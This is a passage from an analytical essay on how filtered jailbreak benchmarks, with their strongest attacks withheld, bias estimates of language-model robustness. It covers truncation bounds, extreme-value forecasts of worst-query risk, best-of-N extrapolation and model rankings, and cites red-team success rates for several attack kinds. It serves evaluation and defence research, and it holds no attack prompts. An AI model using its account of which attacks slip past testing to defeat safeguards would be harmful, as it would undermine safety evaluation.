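In the first row, the mean is known to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the best attack's success rate could be anywhere from near zero to 100%. A public set may therefore give a nearly perfect estimate of the average while being useless for estimating the worst case.

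Knowing the filter rule can tighten the bounds. In the exponential example, every withheld attack succeeds at least 63% of the time, which raises the lower bound for the full-pool mean from 20% to 43%. The true mean is 50%. The median is fully identified, also at 50%. All 368 withheld attacks belong in the top half of the pool, so an outsider can find the middle of the list without knowing their exact strengths or assuming that strengths are exponential. Molinari's general result for quantiles gives the limit of this method. Without a known limit on the missing values, the α-quantile of the full pool has an upper bound only if at least a share α of the items is visible. For the maximum, α is 1, so the makers would have to publish every attack.

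The last row of the table can be checked against real results. If we treat the Arena's 2,679 benchmark attacks as the full pool, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have an interval of about 0 to 96.5%. Dziemian and colleagues measured rates of 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both rates fall inside the interval, and the gap between them shows that its width matters in practice.

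For b3, an outsider can't calculate w because the number of withheld attacks is unknown. If the withheld attacks score higher on average than the public ones, the mean score of the two sets combined could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1. If they also average no more than 0.56, the reported average for the best 210 attacks, the combined mean is between 0.18 and 0.56, depending on how many were withheld.

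One objection to such bounds is that they are often too wide to be useful. William Cochran, a statistician who helped propose an early version in 1954, later dismissed it for this reason, according to Manski. Manski replies that a wide interval accurately describes what the data show, and that researchers can narrow it only with better data or with assumptions that readers may not believe. His reply is persuasive for filtered benchmarks. Anyone who quotes the public average as the benchmark's average implicitly assumes that the withheld attacks are, on average, as strong as the public ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and it is common in surveys with incomplete answers. It is false here because the benchmark's makers chose which attacks to withhold by their strength. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) confirms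 that when a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself, the data can't determine the mean without further assumptions.

### Strength on one model and scores on another

The discussion so far has assumed that benchmark makers measure an attack's strength on the same model that the outsider tests. In practice, makers filter attacks by their strength against reference models, and most outsiders want to test a different model. An attack that is weak against the reference models may be strong against the new one, and vice versa. Statisticians call this kind of filtering incidental truncation, in which removing items based on one variable also changes the distribution of a correlated variable.

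A standard calculation gives the filter's effect on the tested model's score. Let R be an attack's strength on the reference models and Y its strength on the tested model. Assume R and Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and Y has mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Success rates can't be normal because they are bounded, so both strengths should be on a transformed scale such as log odds.) The makers publish an attack only if R is less than c standard deviations above its own mean.

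The filter lowers the mean of R by φ(c)/Φ(c) standard deviations, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below c. Y is partly predictable from R and partly independent of it. The filter has no effect on the independent part, and the predictable part moves by ρ standard deviations of Y for each standard deviation of R. The mean of Y in the public set is therefore

μ − ρ × σ × φ(c)/Φ(c).

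The table gives the size of this drop in standard deviations of Y.

| Share withheld | φ(c)/Φ(c) | Drop at ρ = 0.9 | Drop at ρ = 0.5 | Drop at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Scores overstate robustness most for models that resemble the reference models. If the makers withhold the strongest half of the pool, a model with a correlation of 0.9 to the reference models faces public attacks that are on average 0.72 standard deviations weaker than the full pool, while a model with a correlation of 0.1 faces attacks of almost full strength. Two equally vulnerable models could therefore get quite different scores because one is more similar to the models that the makers happened to use, which might be earlier versions from the same developer.

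The Arena is an example, although its filter was not a simple cutoff on a normal variable. On the full benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues measured success rates of 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two are about equally vulnerable. On the public set, Qwen's rate is probably near half, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's should be about zero because the filter removed the attacks that worked on it.

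Filtering attacks by their average strength on several reference models, rather than on one, makes the distortion more even between reference models and other models, but it remains large. Suppose attack strengths on any two models have a correlation of 0.5. With a single reference model, the filter's measure of strength has a correlation of 1 with strength on that model and 0.5 with strength on any other. If the makers average over seven reference models, as in b3's selection, the correlation is 0.76 for each of the seven and 0.66 for any other model. Withholding the strongest half of the pool would then lower the average strength of the remaining attacks by 0.60 standard deviations on a reference model and 0.53 on any other. A rule that withholds an attack if it works on any one of the seven would follow a different formula.

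There is some evidence on this from b3, although it comes from the private attacks. These were selected by their average score on seven models, which should make those seven look unusually vulnerable compared with models not used in the selection. Bazinska and colleagues compared the two groups and found similar average scores, which they take as a sign that the data collection introduced no strong bias. Their result is consistent with the small gap predicted for seven reference models. But the seven may have been more secure than the other models to begin with, which would hide the effect. A cleaner test would compare each model's score on the selected attacks with its score on a random sample from the full pool.

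Incidental truncation also affects the bounds on the mean. The general interval, from (1 − w)A to (1 − w)A + w, remains valid on any model because it assumes nothing about the withheld attacks. The tighter interval is no longer guaranteed to hold, because an attack withheld under a 63% cutoff on the reference models may succeed less than 63% of the time on the tested model, or may not rank in the top half there. However, if success on the reference models correlates only weakly with success on the tested model, some attacks that are strong against the tested model will be in the public set, where the outsider can find them.

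If the makers published each public attack's reference score, an outsider could estimate how the tested model's results change with that score. Withholding attacks with high reference scores does not distort the slope of that relationship if it is a straight line. An outsider who also knew the average reference score of the withheld attacks could extend the line to estimate the tested model's mean result over the full pool. This estimate assumes that the same line holds above the cutoff, which the public attacks can't confirm.

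Outsiders would see more of the range of attack strengths if the filter's cutoff varied at random from attack to attack, independently of strength. Benchaira, Meraghni and Necir (2015) study this kind of truncation in *Tail product-limit process for truncated data*, using the example of insurance claims, where the upper limit on payment may be random. Some large values appear when the cutoff happens to be high, and statisticians can give these more weight to make up for the missing ones. This works only if the cutoffs are sometimes high enough for the largest values to appear. A benchmark filter with a fixed cutoff never publishes an attack above it, and a filter based on a correlated measure of strength violates the independence assumption.

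### Zero successes in 95 attacks

Suppose a developer runs the Arena's 95 public attacks once each against a new model and none succeeds. The developer would like to report more than "0%", and there is a standard way to do so. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of 95 failures in a row is (1 − p)^95. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3.1%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 3.2%.)

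The calculation treats the 95 attacks as a random sample, so the bound applies only to the population they came from, which is attacks that broke Qwen and failed against a list of closed models. It does not apply to the 2,584 attacks that Gray Swan kept private, because the 95 were not drawn at random from a pool that included them. Applying the bound to the full benchmark could greatly understate a model's attack success rate. If Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on the public set, as the filter makes likely, the calculation would give a bound of 3.1%, but its actual rate on the full benchmark was more than 14 times as high. The bound would happen to be correct for Claude Opus 4.5, whose actual rate was 2.5%, but the developer could not tell from the public results which of the two cases applied.

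The 95 public attacks make up 3.5% of the full benchmark. Even if attacks of that kind succeeded at the upper bound of 3.1%, they would add only 0.1 percentage points to the full benchmark's mean success rate. In the worst case, the withheld attacks could add up to 96.5 points.

Running each public attack 100 times would show more precisely how often those 95 attacks work. If none of the 9,500 runs succeeded, their average success rate would be below about 0.03%. But the developer would still have tried only 95 different attacks. Even if as many as 3.1% of similar attacks worked every time, a sample of 95 could plausibly include none of them. The developer can lower that 3.1% figure only by testing new attacks of the same kind.

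The attacks also have to be independent, which is doubtful when participants reuse their own templates. If the 95 attacks were really 19 templates with five near-copies each, and all copies of a template worked or failed together, the developer would have only 19 independent results, and the upper bound would rise from 3.1% to about 15%.

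## Extrapolating to the strongest attack when the top of the sample is missing

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that uses a sample to estimate how large rare values can get, even when the sample may not contain any of them. Hydrologists use it for floods and insurers for very large claims. Researchers have recently applied it to prompts, using a test of 1,000 to forecast how well the best of 100,000 would work. Such a forecast relies on the highest values in the sample, which a filtered benchmark withholds.

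### The extreme-value theorem

Suppose we draw n independent values from one distribution and keep only the largest. If we do this many times, the maxima form a distribution of their own, which moves upward as n grows. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if this distribution settles into a fixed shape once we shift and rescale it, that shape must belong to a single family. Beirlant and colleagues write the family as

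G(y) = exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)),

where ξ is a shape parameter. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−y)).

The sign of ξ separates three kinds of tail. If ξ is positive, the values have no upper limit and the share above a level x falls like a power of x. The exponent, 1/ξ, is the tail index, which measures how quickly extreme values become rare. With a tail index of 2, doubling x divides the share above it by four. If ξ is zero, the limit is a Gumbel distribution. The simplest tail of this type is exponential, where each fixed increase in x divides the share by the same factor. If ξ is negative, the values have a finite maximum.

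The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages, in that most details of the original distribution stop mattering. A statistician can therefore estimate a few parameters from the top of a sample and extend the fitted tail beyond it. But the theorem describes a limit for large n, without giving the sample size needed, and it assumes that all the values come from the same distribution.

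A filter with a fixed cutoff changes the type of tail. Beirlant and colleagues note that a distribution truncated at a fixed point has ξ = −1, whatever its original tail. The theorem still applies to a benchmark's public set, but there it describes the effect of the filter rather than the original tail.

The use of extreme-value theory in security has drawn criticism before. In 2018, Weng and colleagues used it for CLEVER, a score that estimates how much an attacker must alter an image to change a classifier's answer. CLEVER samples points near the image, measures how steeply the classifier's output changes at each, and fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest slopes to estimate the steepest slope nearby. Ian Goodfellow objected the same year that CLEVER can greatly overestimate the robustness of a classifier with masked gradients, whose output is flat at almost every sampled point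 and jumps somewhere in between. The fitted distribution misses these jumps because the sampled slopes don't reflect them. Goodfellow also pointed out that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound on the alteration needed, so a smaller alteration might still succeed.

### The Gumbel-tail method

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before release, but users will send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts the model will receive.

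They first estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A prompt that works 1% of the time scores −1.53, one that works 50% of the time scores 0.37, and one that works 99% of the time scores 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 100%.

Next, they rank the prompts by score and take the top ten. For each one, they compute S, the share of prompts that score at least as high. If the tail is Gumbel-type, ln S is approximately linear in the score at high scores, so they fit a line through the ten points by least squares. To forecast the best of n prompts, they extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

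The theorem allows two types of tail besides the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Trying more prompts is also a kind of search, so they suggest that the best score might improve in a similar way. This is only an analogy, and the main evidence for the method is how well it worked.

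To test it, they used a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute exactly without sampling outputs.

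The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 test prompts reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

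Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to a real jailbreak evaluation. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of information. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and in 75% of cases they were right about whether it would exceed 50%.

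An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so a figure of 34% means that the forecasts tended to be too high. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces at least part of this to how the method assigns ranks. It places the highest of 1,000 scores at a share of 1 in 1,001, but on a logarithmic scale the true share is on average smaller than that. The fitted line therefore rises too quickly, and the forecast for a large deployment is too high, which is the better direction to err in a safety test.

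As Jones and colleagues state, the method depends on the test prompts and the later prompts coming from the same distribution. They studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model, and an adaptive attacker would change the distribution. A benchmark filter also changes it, before the outsider runs any tests.

### A forecast with and without the top ten prompts

In a simplified example, suppose a benchmark's makers have 1,000 prompts whose scores lie exactly on the line

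ψ = −3 + 0.3 × ln(1/S).

The best prompt, with S = 1/1,000, has a score of −0.93 and works 8.0% of the time. The tenth best works 0.64% of the time. A line through the top ten scores recovers the formula. At S = 1/100,000, the line gives a score of 0.45, or a success rate of 53%, so the makers would correctly conclude that the best of 100,000 such prompts would work about half the time.

Now suppose they withhold the top ten. An outsider receives 990 prompts, the best of which works 0.56% of the time. This prompt is really the eleventh best of 1,000, but the outsider has no reason to plot it at anything other than 1 in 990. In the same way, the twentieth best looks like the tenth. The true shares for these two prompts differ by a factor of 1.8, while the shares the outsider assigns to them differ by a factor of ten. Their scores differ by only 0.18, so stretching that small rise over a factor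 of ten reduces the slope from 0.3 to 0.08. A line through the first and last of the ten points reaches a score of only −1.29 at S = 1/100,000, which means a success rate of 2.7%. (A least-squares fit to all ten points gives 3.3%.)

The table repeats this two-point calculation for different numbers of withheld prompts.

| Prompts withheld | Best remaining prompt | Slope of the line | Forecast for the best of 100,000 |
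|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 0.30 | 53% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.22 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.12 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 0.08 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.18% | 0.05 | 0.62% |

Withholding just one prompt out of 1,000 lowers the forecast by 20 percentage points. When ten are withheld, the makers have three prompts that work more often than the outsider forecasts for the best of 100,000.

The 2.7% forecast, which is too low for the full pool, is too high for the public prompts. The makers' filter lets through only prompts that work about 0.6% of the time or less, so even 100,000 prompts that passed it would include none that worked 2.7% of the time.

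If the makers revealed that they had withheld ten prompts, the outsider could plot the remaining top ten at their true ranks, from 11 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. The line would again give 53%. Real scores would scatter around the line, so neither this forecast nor the one from the intact sample would be exact. With the most efficient estimate of the slope from ten scores, one standard error either way covers 28% to 73% for the intact top ten, and 26% to 74% for the next ten at their true ranks. Knowing the number of missing prompts would restore nearly all the precision, provided that the line continues above the cutoff.

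### Tests with rare kinds of prompts missing

The example assumes a perfectly straight tail. Schwarzer and Niekum studied what happens to the same forecast when a test lacks a rare kind of prompt that later appears in use. Their experiments more closely resemble a filtered benchmark.

They divide the forecast's error into several parts. One is the random noise from the ranks, whose distribution is the same for every model apart from its scale. Another comes from curvature. If extreme scores become rare more slowly than a straight line implies, the forecast will tend to be too low, and if they become rare more quickly, too high. A third arises when high-risk prompts are so rare that a small test contains none but a large deployment contains several. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be much too low.

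The researchers saw such underestimates even when nobody had withheld anything. They took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one sample, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

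A second experiment removed the stronger prompts on purpose. It used a game in which a model had to protect a secret password against prompts from several families of jailbreak templates and a few prompts from an automated search. When the researchers made the forecast only from the mildest family and tested it on the others, the squared error in log-probability rose from 3.08 to 13.83. If the logarithms are natural, the typical error grew from a factor of about 6 to a factor of about 41. The error was already large before the removal because search-generated prompts made up only 0.32% of the total and most of the small test sets contained none. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, so the numbers may not apply to other benchmarks, but its setup closely matches a public benchmark that contains only weaker kinds of attack.

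Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. So even if a filter removed only a tiny share of the pool, an outsider can't assume it was harmless.

Their own solution is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, and it worked about as well when the forecast used only the mildest prompts. But the training needed examples of the stronger prompts, which a benchmark's makers could supply and an outsider with only the public set could not.

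### Estimating how many extremes are missing

An outsider who knew how many attacks the makers had withheld could easily make the correction in the worked example. Statisticians have developed ways to estimate this number from the remaining values alone.

The Hill estimator is a standard tool for measuring heavy tails. It averages the logarithms of the q highest values and subtracts the logarithm of the next value down. The result estimates ξ, the inverse of the tail index. To apply it to prompts, we can measure strength as e^ψ, so its logarithm is the score ψ. The Hill estimate is then the average of the top q scores minus the next score down. In the worked example, it estimates the slope of 0.3.

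In *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) simulated 1,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution and plotted this estimate against q. With all the data, the curve fluctuated around a constant level, and a statistician would read ξ from that flat part. After they removed the top 100 values, the curve rose smoothly and steadily, with no flat part from which to read ξ.

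They prove that in large samples the estimate shrinks by the factor

1 − (d/q) × ln(1 + q/d),

where d and q are proportional to the numbers of values removed and used. When these are equal, the factor is 1 − ln 2, or 0.31. In the worked example, it would turn a slope of 0.3 into about 0.09, close to the 0.08 from the two-point line. If the outsider used ten times as many values as the makers had removed, the factor would rise to 0.76. But those extra values would come from further down the distribution, where the tail approximation may no longer hold.

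This formula can also help estimate the number of missing values, because d determines how the curve rises with q. Zou and colleagues calculate the Hill estimate at several values of q and find the combination of d and tail index that makes the observed curve most likely. Their method allows for some deviation from an exact power law and doesn't require knowing the cutoff.

Their work was prompted by a 2012 snapshot of the social network Google+, with 76 million users. The Hill curve for users' follower counts had the smooth, rising shape of a sample without its top values, which suggested that some of the most popular accounts might be missing. They also suggest a check that an outsider could apply to public attacks. If we remove more of the top values and correct for the removal, the estimated tail index should stay about the same. If it drifts, the assumed tail is probably wrong.

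Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues (2014) take a more visual approach to heavy tails with a cutoff in *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions*. They plot the j-th highest of n values at a share of D + j/n instead of j/n, where D is the estimated odds that a value lies above the cutoff. If D is right, the top of the plot should be straight. In the worked example, D is 10/990, and adding it to every share restores the ranks of 11 to 20 almost exactly. The researchers also estimate the cutoff.

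In later work, which includes the diamond mines, Beirlant and colleagues extend this approach to other types of tail and add a formal test for truncation. The test estimates how many values an untruncated tail would have produced above the highest one in the sample. If the expected number is 3, the probability of seeing none is e^−3, or about 5%, which is low enough to conclude that the tail has been cut off.

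We can use this to calculate how many attacks would have to be missing before an outsider noticed. An outsider who knew the exact shape of the tail and used many values for the test would, at the 5% level, detect the removal of the top ten attacks almost every time, but the removal of the single best attack only about 20% of the time. In practice, the outsider has to estimate the shape from the same filtered data, which makes detection harder. Removing the single best attack is therefore close to the light truncation described earlier, which is practically undetectable, yet it cut the forecast in the worked example from 53% to 33%.

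The test also requires the withheld attacks to continue the tail of the public ones. If they form a separate cluster, as in the earlier pool of 10,000, removing them leaves no break in the tail of the public attacks.

Beirlant and colleagues also give a formula for reconstructing quantiles of the original distribution. In the worked example, the 99th percentile of the public set is about the 98th percentile of the full pool, and the formula corrects for this. The derivation covers only quantiles below the cutoff, so any value above it would again depend on an assumed tail.

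### Why attack data rarely meet the conditions

These corrections assume that the values are independent draws from one distribution. Jones and colleagues came close to this by sampling every prompt separately from the same instructions. Participants in a competition like the Arena, however, reuse templates that work. If the ten highest scores in a set all come from versions of one template, the fitted line may reflect only the small differences between those versions. The line would then be almost flat, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would barely exceed the best score already in the set.

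They also assume a sharp cutoff on the quantity that the outsider measures. If the outsider tests a model that was not a reference model, the filter probably removed many, but not all, of the attacks that are strong against that model. A blurred cutoff is harder for a truncation test to detect, but it may distort the forecast less. Suppose the filter in the worked example removed half of the stronger prompts at random. The tail would be thinner but have the same slope, and the forecast would fall only from 53% to 46%. If the filter removed 90% of them, the forecast would still be 28%. A real filter falls between these cases and a sharp cutoff, depending on how closely the tested model resembles the reference models.

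The 100% limit on success rates creates a further problem. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their distribution has ξ = −1, the same as a truncated distribution. An analyst looking at raw success rates would see the tail end abruptly but could not tell whether the benchmark's makers had cut it off or the rates had reached their natural limit. Beirlant and colleagues' method also does not cover this case, because it requires ξ > −1/2. Converting the rates to a scale without an upper limit, as Jones and colleagues do, solves this problem if the probabilities are precise.

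Five runs per attack are usually too few for the Gumbel-tail method. An attack that fails every time has a measured success rate of 0 and a score of minus infinity, while one that always works has a score of plus infinity. Five runs also allow so few different scores that the ten highest in a set may well be identical, in which case they don't determine a slope. To apply the method to a benchmark like b3, an outsider would first have to run the most promising attacks hundreds of times each.

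### Forecasts from repeated sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated small elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling needs. They changed a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

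Such small probabilities matter because attackers can keep trying. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when Angell and colleagues took only its most likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

They also tried to predict the worst-case risk on unseen questions. They had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each and measured the risk for a random 30% of the 7,725 versions. From these results, they predicted the chance that the worst of the other versions would exceed a given risk. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the random split put versions of practically every question in both the measured and unmeasured groups. A filtered benchmark is harder to extrapolate from because its makers choose what to leave out.

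The rewordings also changed the risk by several orders of magnitude, even though they kept the meaning and weren't meant as attacks. Outsiders therefore can't judge a withheld attack's strength from a similarly worded public one, which could be far weaker.

Another line of research extrapolates over the number of attempts. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker tries up to N random variations of each harmful request and needs only one to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive N attempts then falls approximately like N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a success chance near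 zero. If the share broken after n attempts is ASR(n), the forecast for a larger number N is

1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it should break about 84% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated the observed success rate for each request as the true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points, mainly because it assumed that any request that failed in all 100 attempts would never succeed.

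This extrapolation predicts what happens when an attacker uses a known method more often. Correcting a filtered benchmark requires a prediction for a method that the makers have withheld, and an outsider has no measurements from which to estimate that method's α. α can also differ greatly between methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request were less successful on the first attempt than a model trained to generate adversarial suffixes, but they were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had succeeded on 93% of requests under one judge, compared with 75% for the trained model.

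The forecast also assumes that the requests are representative. When Feng and colleagues used only 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9. A smaller sample from the same distribution is therefore a minor problem. But they warn that if the distribution changes, the fitted parameters and every forecast based on them may change. An extrapolation that still works with half the data may therefore fail when the data are filtered.

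Even for a known method and a fixed set of requests, the power law may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. In this account, success chances across requests are roughly log-normal, with fewer extremely resistant requests than in a beta distribution. The share of surviving requests then falls increasingly faster than a fixed power law predicts, so a forecast with a constant α should tend to underestimate the attacker. Feng and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Of their 12 forecasts for 1,000 attempts, nine were too low, two were too high and one was exact.

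Biroli's five-parameter model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, could predict success rates for up to 10,000 variations. It also suggests a different explanation for why other researchers saw attacks suddenly become much more effective after many attempts. Once an attacker has tried often enough to threaten even the most resistant request in a test set, the share of requests that still resist every attempt falls exponentially. A larger set would probably contain requests that are even more resistant, so the sudden change would come later. The apparent turning point may therefore be a property of the test set rather than of the model under attack.

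The attacks in these experiments were simple, and most added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. Biroli expects similar results for any method that generates every variation independently in the same way. The statistical model does not cover attacks that use the results of earlier attempts to improve the next one.

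## When a weakened test set still ranks models correctly

A company choosing between two models may only need to know which would better resist the strongest attacks, not how often those attacks would succeed. The main defence of a filtered benchmark is therefore that it still ranks models correctly, even though it understates how vulnerable each one is. This is true if robustness is a single quantity that works the same way against every attack, although the best models may then score too close together to tell apart. The ranking can be wrong if models differ in the kinds of attack they resist.

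### Robustness as a single number

Suppose each attack has a strength s, each model has a robustness r, and the elicitation probability p depends only on the difference between them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − r.

The left-hand side is the log-odds that an attack succeeds. An attack succeeds half the time on a model whose robustness equals the attack's strength, and each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Exam designers call this the Rasch model, with question difficulty in place of s and candidate ability in place of r.

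| | Robustness 4 | Robustness 6 | Robustness 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of strength 1 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| Attacks of strength 6 | 88% | 50% | 12% |

Under these assumptions, a more robust model has a lower p for every attack, so its average p is also lower over any set of attacks. The ranking therefore stays the same whichever attacks the makers withhold.

Real attacks don't fit the Rasch model perfectly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) multiplies s − r by a number for each test item, called its discrimination, because some items separate safe from unsafe models much more sharply than others. The models' order stays the same, since a positive multiplier can't change which model has the lower p. But the gap between models on weak attacks no longer predicts the gap on strong ones. If the attacks of strength 6 had a discrimination of 0.5, they would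 succeed against the first two models in the table 73% and 50% of the time instead of 88% and 50%, while the results for weak attacks would be unchanged.

### Differences that vanish near zero

The attack success rates of the models with robustness 4 and 6 differ by 38 percentage points on the strong attacks but by only 4 points on the weak ones. Suppose a tester runs 95 weak attacks, the number the Arena published, once on each model. On average, 4.5 attacks will succeed against the less robust model and 0.6 against the other, and the tester will rank the two correctly about 95% of the time.

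Ranking the models with robustness 6 and 8 is much harder. In such tests, no attack succeeds against the robustness-6 model 53% of the time, or against the robustness-8 model 92% of the time. The two models tie in about half the tests, come out in the right order in 44% and in the wrong order in 4% or 5%. The tester would need about 670 weak attacks, or seven runs of each of the 95, to order them as reliably as the first pair. Ninety-five attacks of strength 6 would be more than enough, because they succeed 50% of the time against the robustness-6 model and 12% of the time against the robustness-8 model.

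The same compression probably affects b3. On the private attacks, Grok 4 scored 0.20 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.25 with reasoning enabled. Suppose we treat the scores as success rates and assume that switching to the public attacks cuts the odds of success by the same factor for every model, enough to lower an average of 0.56 to 0.18. These two scores then become about 0.04 and 0.05, and noise could easily hide a gap of 0.01.

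Some attacks are so weak that a model answers unsafely less often with them than without them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the rate of unsafe answers with and without jailbreaks. On average, jailbreaks raised the rate from 11.08% to 18.65%, but they lowered it for Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, so an attacker would do better against those three systems by sending the plain request. Their order under these jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to their order under a jailbreak that works.

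Automated attackers can also stay at a zero success rate. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from prompt injection, describes an attempt to test its defences with PISmith, a program that improves its attacks by learning which ones succeed. Against most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count these runs as evidence of robustness. Two defences that both score zero in such a test could differ greatly in robustness.

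### Attacks that differ in kind

Now suppose a model can resist one kind of attack without resisting another. A benchmark's makers publish 900 attacks of a weaker kind and withhold 100 of a stronger kind. The developer of model A has trained it against the published kind, and the developer of model B has not.

| ASR over | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public set (900 attacks) | 2% | 10% |
| Withheld set (100 attacks) | 60% | 30% |
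| Full pool (1,000 attacks) | 7.8% | 12% |

Model A looks five times as secure as model B on the public set, but an attacker with one of the withheld attacks will succeed twice as often against model A. Model A still has the lower average attack success rate over the full pool, because the withheld attacks are only a tenth of the pool. If they made up more than 21%, model B would have the lower average. So even someone with the full pool could rank either model first, depending on whether they care about the average attack or the strongest.

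A filter can produce a similar reversal without any special training if one of the two models resembles the reference models more than the other does.

In the comparison of eight jailbreak methods by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B was the most vulnerable of the three models to seven of the methods, as scored by an LLM judge. Rewriting the request, for instance, worked on 64% of requests to Vicuna and 4% of requests to Qwen3-8B. But placing the request inside a science-fiction story worked on 32% of requests to Vicuna and 50% of requests to Qwen3-8B, so a benchmark that published only the story attacks would have ranked Qwen3-8B as the least robust. With 50 requests per model, the difference on the story attacks could be chance, and when responses were scored by a simple check for refusal phrases, Vicuna was slightly more vulnerable to them than Qwen3-8B.

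*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tests the single-number theory more directly. It compares a Rasch model, which gives each model a single robustness score, with a method that predicts a model's weaknesses from its similarity to other models. Combining the two works better than using either alone, which suggests that a single number doesn't capture everything about a model's robustness.

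Robustness can also change unevenly across versions of the same model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that ASR fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for the next point release. In that last step, the overall rate tripled, while the rate for one-shot persuasion, the least resource-intensive kind of attack in the study, rose 18-fold, from 0.42% to 7.63%. Some harm categories improved while others got worse. A test set limited to one category could therefore have ranked the versions differently from a test set limited to another.

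### How the number of attempts changes the order

Two models can also swap ranks when the attacks stay the same but the attacker makes more attempts. Suppose every attempt against model C has a 1% chance of success in every situation. Model D is vulnerable in only 30% of situations, but in those each attempt has a 5% chance. With one attempt, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time against C and 1.5% of the time against D, so C looks safer. With 200 attempts per situation, the attacker breaks C in 87% of situations and D in 30%.

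Nguyen and colleagues saw this kind of reversal between attack methods. On Vicuna, rewriting was 32 percentage points ahead of the story attack when rewriting could use up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one. When they limited each method to five responses, rewriting was 50 points behind. They also reduced the number of separate searches rewriting could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

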